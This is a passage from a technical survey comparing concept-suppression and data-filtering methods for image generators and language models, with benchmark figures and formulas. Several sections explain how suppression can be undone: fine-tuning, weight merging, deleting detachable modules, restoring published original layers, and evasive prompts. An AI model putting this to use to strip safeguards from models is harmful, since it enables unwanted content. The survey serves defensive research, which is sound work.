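Sun and colleagues cite EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark by Amara and colleagues, as evidence of a trade-off in permanent edits. Tightening an edit to catch more ways of asking for a target damages things that look similar, but loosening it to protect them lets some targets through.

Deng and colleagues tested suppression on five groups of visually similar ImageNet classes, suppressing two classes in each group and trying to keep three. Their sample pictures include golden retrievers, Labradors, pugs and Chesapeake Bay retrievers. After ScaPre's edit, a classifier recognised 5.8% of the targets and 76.3% of the similar retained classes. UCE lowered recognition of the targets to 2.9%, but it also lowered recognition of the retained classes to 5.6%. The corresponding figures were 55.6% and 57.7% for ESD, and 76.4% and 78.6% for MACE.

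None of the seven competing methods lowered recognition of the target classes more than recognition of the retained classes. With each method, recognition of the retained classes was 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points higher, and the gap was already 2.7 points in the unmodified model. Such similar gaps are odd for methods that work so differently. Deng and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so others need to confirm the size of ScaPre's lead. Still, testing retention only on distant concepts would have hidden UCE's effect on dogs, and testing it only on everyday scenes would have shown just part of that effect.

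Suppressing many specific concepts can also damage the broader concept they belong to. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, shows sample pictures from Stable Diffusion after 10, 30 and 50 celebrities have been suppressed. As the number grows, the model increasingly fails to draw an ordinary "person". This makes sense because celebrities all have human faces and bodies. Each edit weakens some of those shared features, and the effects add up.

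SuPLoRA uses a language model to sort the target concepts into groups under broader concepts, such as celebrities under "person" or macaws and bald eagles under "bird". It then trains one adapter for each group, so 50 celebrities need one set of trained weights instead of 50.

The adapter's structure protects the broader concept. With the adapter's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, a layer with weights $W$ turns an input $h$ into

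$$o=Wh+ABh$$

Tu and colleagues collect the embeddings of many descriptions of "person" and find the main directions in which they lie. They choose $B$ so that it maps all of those directions to zero. Since $B$ acts first, $ABh$ is zero whenever $h$ lies along them, whatever the values in $A$. They keep $B$ fixed and train only $A$, so training can suppress celebrities but can't alter the main features of "person". This is a null-space method that treats the broader concept as the retained concept.

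It should therefore protect the parent better than the siblings. If Bill Clinton is a target and Bill Murray is not, Murray's embedding may differ from "person" in some of the same directions as Clinton's, and $B$ leaves those directions open to change. Tu and colleagues add a training term that preserves the rest of each picture, but it works on pictures of the targets and doesn't cover Murray directly. To protect him, a developer would still need to list him or use a control that recognises the full name.

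### Decoupled controls and weight edits

Most methods that researchers have used to increase the number of suppressed concepts are not decoupled. UCE, SPEED and ScaPre edit the model's weights directly. MACE and SuPLoRA train separate adapters but then merge them into the weights. ESD retrains the model.

SAFREE, CPE and HyperErase leave the original weights unchanged. ETC uses a separate module and keeps the image network and text encoder frozen, but the finished system deliberately alters one layer so that the model doesn't work properly without the module. The two best controls in the test with 2,072 targets were ETC, which is nearly decoupled, and CPE, which is decoupled. But SAFREE, which is also decoupled, had the lowest scores for celebrities and styles, while SPEED, a weight edit, had the lowest for characters.

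These results support the claim about decoupling only indirectly. ETC and CPE seem to succeed because they respond differently to different prompts, which a fixed linear edit can't do. But as Seo and colleagues point out, developers can't merge a non-linear module into the model's weights, so the controls that work best on long lists of concepts have to remain separate components.

Decoupled controls also take work to extend to new concepts. Upman et al. observe that recent methods usually need separate training for each concept, extra parameters or an edited copy of the model. ETC needs no example pictures, whereas MACE needs eight images per concept and SafeCtrl needs ten outlined ones. But for every new name, ETC has to run thousands of sentences through the text encoder and then train the module to handle that name.

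### Names and open categories

The 2,072 targets are almost ideal for suppression because each has a fixed name and most have a distinctive look. Seo and colleagues took the celebrities from 2,306 people the face detector can recognize, the styles from a list of 1,734 that the developers of UCE had compiled, and the names of the characters from a language model. Every test prompt also contains the target's name, because Seo and colleagues inserted it into 50 standard sentences for each kind of concept.

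The study shows that one module can learn to react to about two thousand names, which is useful because a list of artists and actors who have asked to be excluded would be similar. The study doesn't show that the module would react to a description of Pikachu without his name, or to a celebrity's nickname. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms, such as "aircraft" for "airplane", and MACE cut recognition of the blocked object from 83.6% to 10.5% on average. But they suppressed one object at a time, and chose objects partly because synonyms for celebrities and artists are harder to define.

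The long lists of suppressed concepts include hardly any open categories, such as nudity. Lu and colleagues suppressed nudity in a model with no other targets, using the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Detections fell from 743 to 111, so a method that can handle 100 celebrities still didn't fully suppress one open category. Deng and colleagues also tested explicit content separately from their 50 objects, and Seo and colleagues kept it apart from their 2,072 names.

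The HyperErase and SuPLoRA experiments come closest to using a mixed list. Sun and colleagues listed nudity with painters and objects, and Tu and colleagues combined pornographic content with celebrities and objects. But each list contains only one open category, and none of the multi-concept lists in these studies includes violence, hate or self-harm. Researchers have therefore shown that suppression can extend to many more names, but they have not yet tested the effect of adding more open categories.

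## Experiments on other models and on models changed after suppression

Most experiments that suppressed long lists of concepts used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Newer generators process prompts differently, and people who download a model often train it further or merge it with another. To scale across models, a control has to keep working after such changes, with at most modest refitting.

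### Why older controls do not fit newer generators

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embeddings at every denoising step, so a developer using UCE can calculate in advance which keys and values "Pikachu" should produce.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are diffusion transformers, which have no separate cross-attention layers. They put words and image patches into one long sequence and let everything in it attend to everything else. For a small picture in FLUX, the sequence has 512 positions for words and 1,024 for patches. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, divide the resulting attention map into four blocks (they are a different team from SafeCtrl's):

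$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\begin{pmatrix}M^{cc}&M^{cx}\\M^{xc}&M^{xx}\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $c$ stands for the words and $x$ for the patches. The block $M^{xc}$ scores how strongly each patch attends to each word, as the old cross-attention did. But $M^{cx}$ also passes information from the image into the word vectors. The vector for "Pikachu" therefore changes from layer to layer and depends on the partly generated image, so the fixed embedding that UCE's calculation needs exists only at the network's input. In 38 of FLUX's 57 transformer blocks, words and patches also share the same matrices, so an edit aimed at a word can alter the patches directly.

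Researchers can still adapt some older controls to new generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* tests UCE and LocoEdit on such models, but only after changing how LocoEdit finds the layers to edit. When Seo and colleagues moved ETC to Stable Diffusion 3.5, they left out UCE, MACE and CPE because all three act on cross-attention. Their test on the newer model therefore lacks CPE, which had come closest to ETC on the older one.

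### Suppression through attention heads

Each attention layer contains several heads that compute separate attention maps in parallel. FLUX.1-dev, the version Zhang and colleagues used, has 1,368 heads. They measured each head's sensitivity to a word by how strongly the image attends to that word, averaged over the 5% of image patches that attend to it most. Across 1,500 prompts naming 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. In one example, blocking attention to the word "nude" in those heads removed the nudity from the picture, while blocking it in the least sensitive 99% did not.

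The 1,368 measurements together form a kind of signature for a word. Zhang and colleagues could tell which of the 100 objects a word referred to from its signature alone in 98.7% of cases. Their control, AHV-D&S, compares the signature $v$ of each word in a prompt with a stored signature for the unwanted concept and with stored signatures for 100 harmless objects:

$$\Phi=\cos(v,v_{risk})-\max_j\,\cos(v,v_{safe,j})$$

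If $\Phi$ is positive, the word is closer to the unwanted concept than to any of the harmless objects, and AHV-D&S subtracts $50\,\Phi$ from the patches' attention scores for that word. A $\Phi$ of only 0.05 multiplies the word's weight by $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08, before the softmax rescales the weights. In heads that are especially sensitive to the concept, the method lowers the threshold and also weakens words only slightly suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, the method picks out "body" and "skin".

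AHV-D&S intervenes in the early and middle denoising steps, when the signatures are clearest, whereas SafeCtrl's detector becomes accurate only late in the process. Acting early should make AHV-D&S better suited to concepts that depend on composition, but it could also change more of the picture.

On 100 explicit sexual prompts, FLUX with AHV-D&S produced 45.9% as many nudity detections as FLUX with no control. The next best method, EraseAnything, which trains adapters specifically for newer generators, left 61.3%. An adapted form of UCE, an editing method from 2023, left 66.7%, while SAFREE left 90.1% and ESD 94.6%. So some older methods have little effect on the new architecture, but UCE still comes close to EraseAnything.

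AHV-D&S's lead over EraseAnything is also smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to 111 detections without a control, 68 with EraseAnything and 51 with AHV-D&S. Bellies account for nine of the 17 detections in the difference between the two controls, and breasts for only four. AHV-D&S leaves 39% of the detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks, while EraseAnything leaves 48%. Human judges also saw a limited improvement. Three people rated the pictures from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit), and the average fell from 3.70 without a control to 2.84 with EraseAnything and 2.39 with AHV-D&S.

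Zhang and colleagues also suppressed four open categories at once, which the long-list experiments did not do. On 1,000 prompts, AHV-D&S reduced detections of blood to 33.4% of the original number, horror to 52.3%, weapons to 35.2% and drug use to 22.7%. No competing method got below 75% in any category. Harmless pictures changed more than they did when nudity was the only target, with an FID on everyday scenes of 28.56 against 22.16. The two tests differ in the kind of category as well as the number, and blood and weapons may overlap more with ordinary scenes than nudity does. The result still suggests that each open category a developer adds does some harm to retained concepts.

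The transfer test used Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer. AHV-D&S reduced nudity detections to 38.0% of the original number without changing how well pictures matched harmless prompts. This shows that the method works on Qwen-Image, but Zhang and colleagues tested no competing control there, so the result doesn't show how it compares with other methods. The stored signatures presumably can't be reused, because each has one entry per attention head and a model with a different set of heads needs new ones. A developer can produce them by running prompts through the new model, without any training.

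This flexibility makes image generation slower. On one A800 graphics processor, FLUX took 5.8 seconds to generate an image without a control or with UCE, and 8.2 seconds with AHV-D&S.

### Replacing one layer

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* proposes BLOCK, which works at a point that very different generators have in common. Between the text encoder and the network that draws the image, these models have a narrow layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the image network can use. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but passes the information through a much larger set of features. For each word or part of a word, only 32 features are active:

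$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

The input $x$ comes from the text encoder, and $\hat{y}$ goes to the image network. Each active feature $i$ contributes its activation $z_i$ times its own column $w_i$ of $W_{dec}$. To block "Van Gogh", the developer finds the features that the name activates, pairs each one with a feature that the empty prompt activates, and overwrites its column:

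$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(i)}}{z^{t}_{i}}\;w_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $z^t_i$ is the feature's activation for the target, $\pi(i)$ is the partner feature, and $z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(i)}$ is the partner's activation for the empty prompt. When a user types "Van Gogh" again, $z^t_i$ cancels out and the image network receives the same input as for an empty prompt. Any retained concept that shares one of these features also changes, so the method depends on how well the transcoder separates concepts.

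The researchers tested BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model that builds a picture by predicting successively finer versions of it rather than by removing noise. They used a vision-language model to check whether the pictures still showed the target. It recognised the style in 84 of 89 sampled pictures in which two human raters agreed that the style was present.

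The paper reports how often the judge failed to detect the target. This measure makes suppression look stronger for styles that a generator already draws badly. The table below gives the share of pictures in which the judge did detect the target, with the unmodified models included for comparison.

| Generator | Objects: no control | Objects: BLOCK | Objects: UCE | Styles: no control | Styles: BLOCK | Styles: UCE |
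|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3% | 32.0% | 15.6% | 62.1% | 30.4% | 38.2% |
| FLUX | 95.3% | 6.8% | 12.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 32.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6% | 8.8% | 27.5% | 38.8% | 13.2% | 31.4% |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4% | 9.8% | 24.7% | 63.2% | 14.6% | 23.3% |

UCE had no visible effect on styles in FLUX. Its published success rate there is 67.4%, but the unmodified model already failed to produce a recognisable style in 68.2% of pictures. BLOCK reduced styles on every generator and mostly preserved other objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, the judge recognised blocked objects about twice as often after BLOCK as after UCE, although UCE did more harm to retained objects.

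BLOCK is the strongest evidence so far that one method can work across quite different generators, though it must be refitted for each. Training the transcoder took about 11 minutes for the smaller Infinity model and 101 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5. After that, each new concept took roughly a second or less, and generating each image took 0.17 to 0.60 seconds longer.

The figure of one second per concept holds only if the transcoder already represents the concept well. When the researchers trained it on five of the ten styles, the judge still recognised 28.8% of blocked styles from the training set and 47.4% of those outside it. A developer who wants good suppression of an artist missing from the training prompts may have to retrain the transcoder. If the list of blocked concepts grows every week, the developer might have to do this fairly often.

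Different teams also report different results for the same control on the same generator. On the I2P prompts with FLUX, UCE left 29% of nudity detections in the BLOCK tests and 54% in the AHV-D&S tests. EraseAnything left 33% and 72%. The two teams may have used different detector settings, selections of prompts or versions of the edit, so the gap between the results for BLOCK and AHV-D&S is little evidence of which suppresses better. When users wrote prompts to evade suppression, BLOCK and AHV-D&S each let through less than the methods they were compared with, but neither stopped such prompts completely.

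### Editing the prompt

A control that changes only the prompt should transfer most easily, because every text-to-image model accepts text. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes such a control. It builds a graph of the words in the text encoder's vocabulary, linking two words if their embeddings are similar enough. When a developer blocks "bear", the control collects the eight most closely connected words within two links of it. It then deletes any word in the user's prompt that depends strongly on this cluster. The image network receives the shortened prompt and needs no modification.

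For ten concepts, the whole process took 1.73 seconds, compared with 6.14 for SPEED and 389 for MACE. In experiments with cartoon characters, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.63 to 16.92. FID for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu was exactly zero, which means their pictures did not change.

An FID of zero shows only that the control did not react to "Pikachu" when Snoopy was the target. If the control finds nothing to delete, the model receives the original prompt and produces the original picture. Testing concepts closer to the target would be more informative. In the paper's illustration, the cluster around "bear" includes "panda", so a user who asked for a panda might get a picture without one. The graph also works with words that name the target, so it has little to act on if someone describes Snoopy as a white cartoon beagle on a red kennel.

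Han and colleagues tested GrOCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. They used 80 prompt templates for four characters, and the sample pictures from all three models show the targets missing and other characters intact. They give no counts for this comparison. Still, the result is plausible, because the method's success depends mainly on finding the right word, which does not involve the image network.

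The five controls tested on several models differ in how much work a developer has to repeat. CALM, in the last row, is for language models.

| Control | Models tested | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| GrOCE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, FLUX.1-schnell | A new word graph if the text encoder changes |
| AHV-D&S | FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image | New signatures, no training |
| BLOCK | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, two Infinity models | A new transcoder, 11 to 101 minutes |
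| ETC | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 | New concept distributions and a new module |
| CALM | Versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 | New concept directions and matrices |

Only GrOCE comes close to transferring to other models unchanged, but the tradeoff is that it does not take the image into account. AHV-D&S can recognise a risky combination of individually harmless words because it uses the model's attention, which also makes its signatures specific to that model.

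### Suppression in language models

Language models are a further test because they produce text one token at a time and have no image in which to locate a concept. In *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) remove directions associated with harmful answers from the model's last layer. They aim to change what the model says when it would otherwise comply with a harmful request, without forcing it to refuse.

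CALM starts from 4,000 harmful questions, each with one answer that complies and one that declines. The developer averages the last-layer embeddings of each answer and applies a whitening transformation $W$, which rescales the space so that its dimensions no longer correlate. After removing what these answers share with ordinary conversation, the developer finds the main directions among the harmful answers and among the harmless ones. A rotation $Q$ lines these directions up with separate axes. While the model writes, CALM sets the harmful axes to zero and reverses the other steps:

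$$\tilde{x}=W^{-1}Q^{-1}P\,Q\,W(x-\mu)+\mu$$

Here $x$ is the embedding for the next token, $\mu$ is the average embedding, and $P$ is a matrix with zeros for the harmful axes and ones for the others. This requires little computation because a developer can multiply all the matrices together beforehand. For Llama 3 8B, the result has about 17 million entries, roughly 0.2% of the model's eight billion weights.

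Belo and colleagues compared eight model versions with and without CALM on four sets of prompts, using a larger language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. CALM made the answers less harmful in 23 of the 32 comparisons and more harmful in nine. It helped in all 12 comparisons on Llama 3 models and six of eight on Phi-3, but only five of 12 on Gemma 2. Compared with ProFS, an earlier method that also removes directions but doesn't use whitening, CALM did better in 17 comparisons and worse in 15.

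The researchers measured the loss of usefulness with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a text. A good control raises perplexity for harmful answers without changing it for harmless ones. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, removing 20 directions raised it from 5.9 to 8.8 for harmful answers, but also from 3.9 to 5.6 for harmless ones. The damage was much greater in Gemma 2, where removing five or more directions pushed perplexity above 150. This suggests that the model could no longer write normal text.

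The paper claims that CALM can handle as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. The Gemma results contradict this in practice, since Gemma's embeddings have thousands of dimensions and removing even a handful of concepts was too much. Belo and colleagues also report unstable calculations and unusually high perplexity in preliminary tests on other models, so refitting isn't always enough to make the method work on another model.

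CALM's directions don't correspond neatly to entries on a list either. A person labels each direction after the calculation finds it, by reading the answers that score highest on it. In Gemma 2 9B, one axis represented identity theft at one end and bomb-making at the other. A developer who removed it would suppress both and could not easily unblock only one.

### What further training can bring back

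All these results are for models as their developers released them. When a model's weights are open, users often fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Even if their purpose is harmless, they may weaken the suppression without knowing it.

The formula for collateral damage shows how this could happen in one edited layer. Suppose a closed-form edit moves the target $c$ by some amount $D$. A related word $e$, with cosine similarity $\rho$ to the target, then moves by $\rho D$. If a user notices that pictures of $e$ have got worse, and trains the model until that word produces its old output again, the smallest weight change that achieves this is

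$$\Delta W=-\rho\,D\,e^{\top}$$

when $c$ and $e$ both have length one. This change also affects the target:

$$\Delta W\,c=-\rho^{2}D$$

So repairing the neighbour undoes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the suppression. In the earlier toy example, "mouse" had a similarity of 0.8 to "Pikachu", so a user who restored "mouse" would undo 64% of the edit on "Pikachu". Restoring "hamster" as well would undo all of it, because the two words span the whole space of that example.

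These percentages are not forecasts, because real fine-tuning changes many layers and learns from pictures instead of solving for the smallest change. Experiments could still test the calculation's prediction that edits that do more harm to neighbouring concepts should wear off sooner, because users have more to repair. A null-space edit that leaves listed neighbours unchanged should last longer when people train on those neighbours, but not when they train on concepts missing from the list.

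Merging weakens an edit more directly. People often combine two models by averaging their weights. If one contains an edit $\Delta W$ and the other is the unedited original, a merge that gives the original a share $a$ produces

$$(1-a)(W+\Delta W)+aW=W+(1-a)\,\Delta W$$

Mixing the edited model equally with the original keeps half of the edit. The output for "Pikachu" then lies halfway between Pikachu and the chosen destination, and finding out whether people would still recognise him requires a test. The same happens when the edited model is mixed with a harmless fine-tune of the original, apart from whatever the fine-tuning added.

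Decoupled controls don't lose strength in this way, since fine-tuning the generator doesn't change them, but they may no longer match the model. AHV-D&S compares attention patterns with signatures from the original FLUX, and fine-tuning could shift those patterns until a risky word's pattern is closer to a harmless object's signature. Changes to the image network wouldn't affect GrOCE, but fine-tuning can also give a word a new meaning, which its graph would not include. The operator could recalculate the signatures or the graph if they know the model has changed.

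The main experiments on BLOCK, ETC and AHV-D&S do not test whether suppression survives further training by users, though BLOCK's tests do cover later edits by the developer. The researchers suppressed up to ten styles, either all at once or one after another, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. When they added the styles one by one, the combined scores for UCE and LocoEdit dropped sharply, while BLOCK's declined gradually. BLOCK gives the same result whether styles are suppressed together or one at a time, because each new block overwrites only the columns for its own features.

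That test combines suppression and retention in a single score, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from blocked styles returning and how much from damage to other pictures. The HyperErase experiments measured the two effects separately, and nudity came back fully after the researchers trained the system on 13 more concepts.

Belo and colleagues tested CALM on several models, including three from which third parties had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. CALM made the answers more harmless in 11 of 12 comparisons on these three, against 12 of 20 on the other models. The altered models probably had more room for improvement. This small amount of evidence suggests that a separate control can restore some safety after training-based safeguards have been removed, if whoever runs the altered model chooses to use it and computes the directions for that model.

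### Modules that anyone can delete

Decoupled controls are easy to deploy because an operator can attach them without retraining the model. For the same reason, someone who downloads the model and its control can easily leave the control out. AHV-D&S, GrOCE and CALM all run as additional steps around an otherwise complete model. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that users can send prompts but cannot change the model or its safeguards. This is reasonable for a company's own service, but it fails once the model is on someone else's computer.

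BLOCK is meant to solve the problem by replacing a layer the model needs with a transcoder. Deleting the transcoder breaks the connection between the prompt and the picture, so the paper calls the intervention "non-removable even under white-box access", meaning access to all the weights. But this holds only if the user has no copy of the original layer. The companies behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the models in the tests, have already published theirs, so users can still get the unprotected versions. BLOCK could offer more protection in a new model whose developer installs it before the first release.

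ETC goes further and deliberately damages the model. Seo and colleagues add structured noise to the weights $W_{proj}$ of the layer that passes the module's output to the image network:

$$W_{cor}=W_{proj}+\alpha\,e\,p^{\top}$$

The columns of $p$ are the main directions of the target concepts' embeddings, $e$ is a random matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. The module is then retrained until the damaged layer, with the module in front of it, gives the same outputs as the intact layer did with the earlier module. The image network receives nearly the same information as before, but it receives nonsense if the module is removed.

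Seo and colleagues compared three types of noise, all of equal size, to choose which to use. They tested each in a model with 50 suppressed celebrities. The table shows how often a detector recognised retained celebrities, and the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on everyday scenes.

| Noise in the layer | Celebrities, module deleted | Celebrities, module in place | CLIP score, module deleted | CLIP score, module in place |
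|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 3.7% | 79.3% | 21.12 | 29.42 |
| A few random directions | 4.6% | 85.8% | 20.57 | 30.16 |
| Directions of the targets | 7.2% | 89.4% | 23.36 | 30.87 |

The original model scored 90.9% and 31.01. With noise along the targets' directions, the protection therefore affects ordinary users very little, and deleting the module ruins the model for most purposes. Both results depend on the amount of noise. With a hundredth of the chosen amount, deleting the module hardly degraded the pictures, so the noise was no deterrent. At a hundred times the chosen amount, the module could no longer repair the damage, and recognition of retained celebrities fell to 0.04%.

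This counters simple deletion, but it has the same gap as BLOCK, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been public since 2022 and anyone with the original file has the intact layer. The tests also measure what happens when somebody deletes the module, but not how much training it would take to make the damaged model usable without it. The image network stays frozen and can still draw every target, so the protection depends on a single layer.

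By the strict definition, the result is no longer decoupled, because the developer has changed the generating model's weights and the model depends on the module. The developer keeps some of the advantages of decoupling, since anyone who holds the intact layer can run the original model internally, train a new module when the list changes, or give a licensed customer a version with fewer blocks. People who download the model have none of these options. For them, ETC works like an edit to the weights, except that it adds a component to run.

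Protection against deletion also restricts users with legitimate objections. If the module blocks an artist's name by mistake, a museum that runs the model locally cannot switch the control off for an exhibition catalogue and has to wait for the developer to publish a corrected version. Developers of open models therefore have to choose how far the control should depend on users' cooperation. A detachable module keeps the model intact and lets users correct errors, but it also lets them remove the suppression whenever they want.

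## Experiments that compare suppression with controlling the training data

Every control described so far starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. A developer can also leave the concept out of the training data, or train the model so that its knowledge of the concept is concentrated in a part that can be removed. Both approaches require a new training run, so they are worth using only if they work clearly better than suppression.

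### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In 2022, Stability AI tried filtering on a large scale by removing explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made explicit pictures harder to produce. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that it had to stop people from generating either pornography or images of children. Users also found that they could no longer get images in particular artists' styles, but Mostaque attributed this to a change in how the model encodes data, not to filtering.

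Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that, despite the filter, models in the 2.x series still produced sexually explicit images in later studies. The SafeCtrl team, for instance, found plenty of nudity to suppress in version 2.1. Some users nevertheless thought the filter removed too much. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that they could train the open model further on the missing content.

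The release can't show how much filtering reduces ordinary image quality, because Stability AI changed the training data and the encoding at the same time. Either change could make images worse. A fair test requires training the same network with and without the unwanted images.

### How Pristine Models divide a picture

Filtering out a photograph of a rifle on sand also removes what a model could learn from it about sand, metal and shadows. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to keep that information by giving each attention layer safe, unsafe and shared branches, each with its own weights. A language model splits each training caption between the branches. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "A dark object resting on sand" for the shared one. If the picture shows nothing restricted, the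 name of its subject goes to the safe branch instead.

The image features $x$ then receive the output of two branches:

$$x\leftarrow x+\Delta x_{shared}+\Delta x_{mode}$$

The "mode" is safe or unsafe, depending on the picture. Before anyone uses the model, the developer detaches the unsafe branch.

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows the intended effect. The digits 0 to 4 are safe and 5 to 9 are unsafe, and thick strokes occur only among the unsafe digits. The researchers split the caption "a thick digit 9" into "a digit 9" for the unsafe branch and "a thick digit" for the shared branch. Once they detach the unsafe branch, the model cannot draw a 9 but can draw a thick 4, although the training data contained none.

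The shared branch also trains on the pictures of rifles, so it could still learn the unwanted concept. The split captions make this less likely but don't prevent it, so how well the separation works has to be measured.

### Results on ImageNet

Sundara Rajan and colleagues allowed 131 ImageNet classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and restricted the other 869. They trained two kinds of network from scratch: a diffusion transformer called MMJiT and the cross-attention network from Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested class. Balanced accuracy combines retention and suppression in the same way as Seo and colleagues' score. FID and VQAScore cover retained classes only. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its whole prompt, and higher is better.

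| Network and training | Retained classes | Restricted classes | Balanced accuracy | FID | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, all data | 82% | 67% | 0.47 | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion, safe data only | 80% | 2% | 0.88 | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion, Pristine | 81% | 0% | 0.89 | 8.35 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT, all data | 83% | 56% | 0.58 | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| MMJiT, safe data only | 79% | 0% | 0.88 | 8.23 | 0.63 |
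| MMJiT, Pristine | 91% | 0% | 0.95 | 7.32 | 0.75 |
| MMJiT, separated after training | 86% | 0% | 0.93 | – | – |

Filtering alone suppressed the restricted classes almost completely, so Pristine's main advantage is quality. It recovered 59% to 85% of the loss in FID caused by filtering, and about three quarters of the loss in VQAScore. Its extra parameters don't explain this, because a filtered MMJiT model of almost the same size did no better than the smaller filtered model. Suppression also remained fairly effective when prompts described a restricted class without naming it. On these prompts, the classifier recognised 2.8% of the targets with the Stable Diffusion network and 6.2% with MMJiT, compared with 32.3% and 40.2% for the full-data models.

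Dogs are an easy case because they look alike and differ from almost everything else in ImageNet. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues allowed 150 randomly chosen classes instead, every model generated the retained classes less accurately. With the Stable Diffusion network, Pristine lost its small lead over filtering in accuracy. The classifier recognised 54% of retained classes after Pristine training, 55% after filtering and 71% after training on all the data. With MMJiT, Pristine's lead over filtering in balanced accuracy grew from 0.07 to 0.16, although the classifier recognised only 39% of its retained classes. Pristine had a much better FID than the filtered model on both networks (11.44 against 18.32 with Stable Diffusion, and 9.46 against 19.09 with MMJiT).

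The result in the last row of the table seriously challenges the idea that separation has to happen from the start. The researchers took the finished full-data model, replaced its attention layers with the three branches and retrained it on all the original data. The resulting model came within 0.02 of Pristine's balanced accuracy. It was also slightly better at drawing dogs in materials, such as bronze, that had appeared in training mainly on other objects, with a similarity score of 0.748 against 0.740.

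Late separation did worse on recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. For restricted classes, recall was 54% after late separation, 22% with Pristine and 5% with safe data only. Images generated after late separation still resembled the restricted material more, even though the classifier no longer recognised the objects. Some of that resemblance could come from harmless backgrounds. Retraining on the full dataset also takes far more computation than the edits developers usually apply to finished models.

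### Suppression on the same test

Sundara Rajan and colleagues applied four existing suppression methods to the full-data Stable Diffusion network. UCE did best, reducing recognition of restricted classes from 67% to 7% while keeping recognition of retained classes at 79%. Recognition of restricted classes was 24% with SPEED, 28% with SAFREE and 30% with ScaPre. UCE's balanced accuracy of 0.85 was not far below Pristine's 0.89, but its images followed prompts poorly, with a VQAScore of 0.31. Even the model trained only on safe data scored 0.48, and its FID was also better than UCE's (10.72 against 12.43).

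On this test, plain filtering beat the best suppression method on both blocking and quality. However, the test puts suppression at a disadvantage because the list covers 87% of everything the model was meant to learn. A real list might include thousands of names but exclude most ordinary subjects. The test also omits ETC and CPE, the non-linear controls that performed best with 2,072 names. The only decoupled control it includes is SAFREE, which had already performed badly on much shorter lists.

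### Results on a broader set of pictures

CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, is closer to the training data of commercial models. Sundara Rajan and colleagues restricted 11 categories, including firearms, fictional characters, children, famous paintings, dogs and jeans. A vision-language model tagged about 38% of the images as containing at least one of these. Because the images often have no single main subject, the researchers used only a shared branch and an unsafe branch, which also means that users' prompts don't need to be split.

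The researchers then used 5,500 prompts to request restricted content and had a vision-language model judge the resulting pictures. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well a model follows harmless prompts.

| Training | Restricted content produced | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Safe data only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

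Pristine let through more than twice as much as filtering, but it recovered 61% of the quality lost on DPG-Bench and only 29% on PRISM-Bench. A company might accept that trade-off for some categories, such as jeans, but probably not for firearms. The published averages don't show how the results differ between categories.

All three rates may be too low, because the judge is instructed to reject a category when the object looks malformed. A badly drawn gun therefore counts as suppressed. The 11 categories also don't include nudity, violence or hate, so this experiment provides little evidence about the open categories that have been hardest to suppress.

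### Filtered text and later fine-tuning

Sundara Rajan and colleagues do not report testing whether fine-tuning brings restricted concepts back after the unsafe branch is removed. Research on language models has examined this question further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that matched a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a small classifier to be checked again. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated tests.

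The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by suppression methods withstood. The main suppression method was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This may be the more important result for users who adapt a model with no bad intentions.

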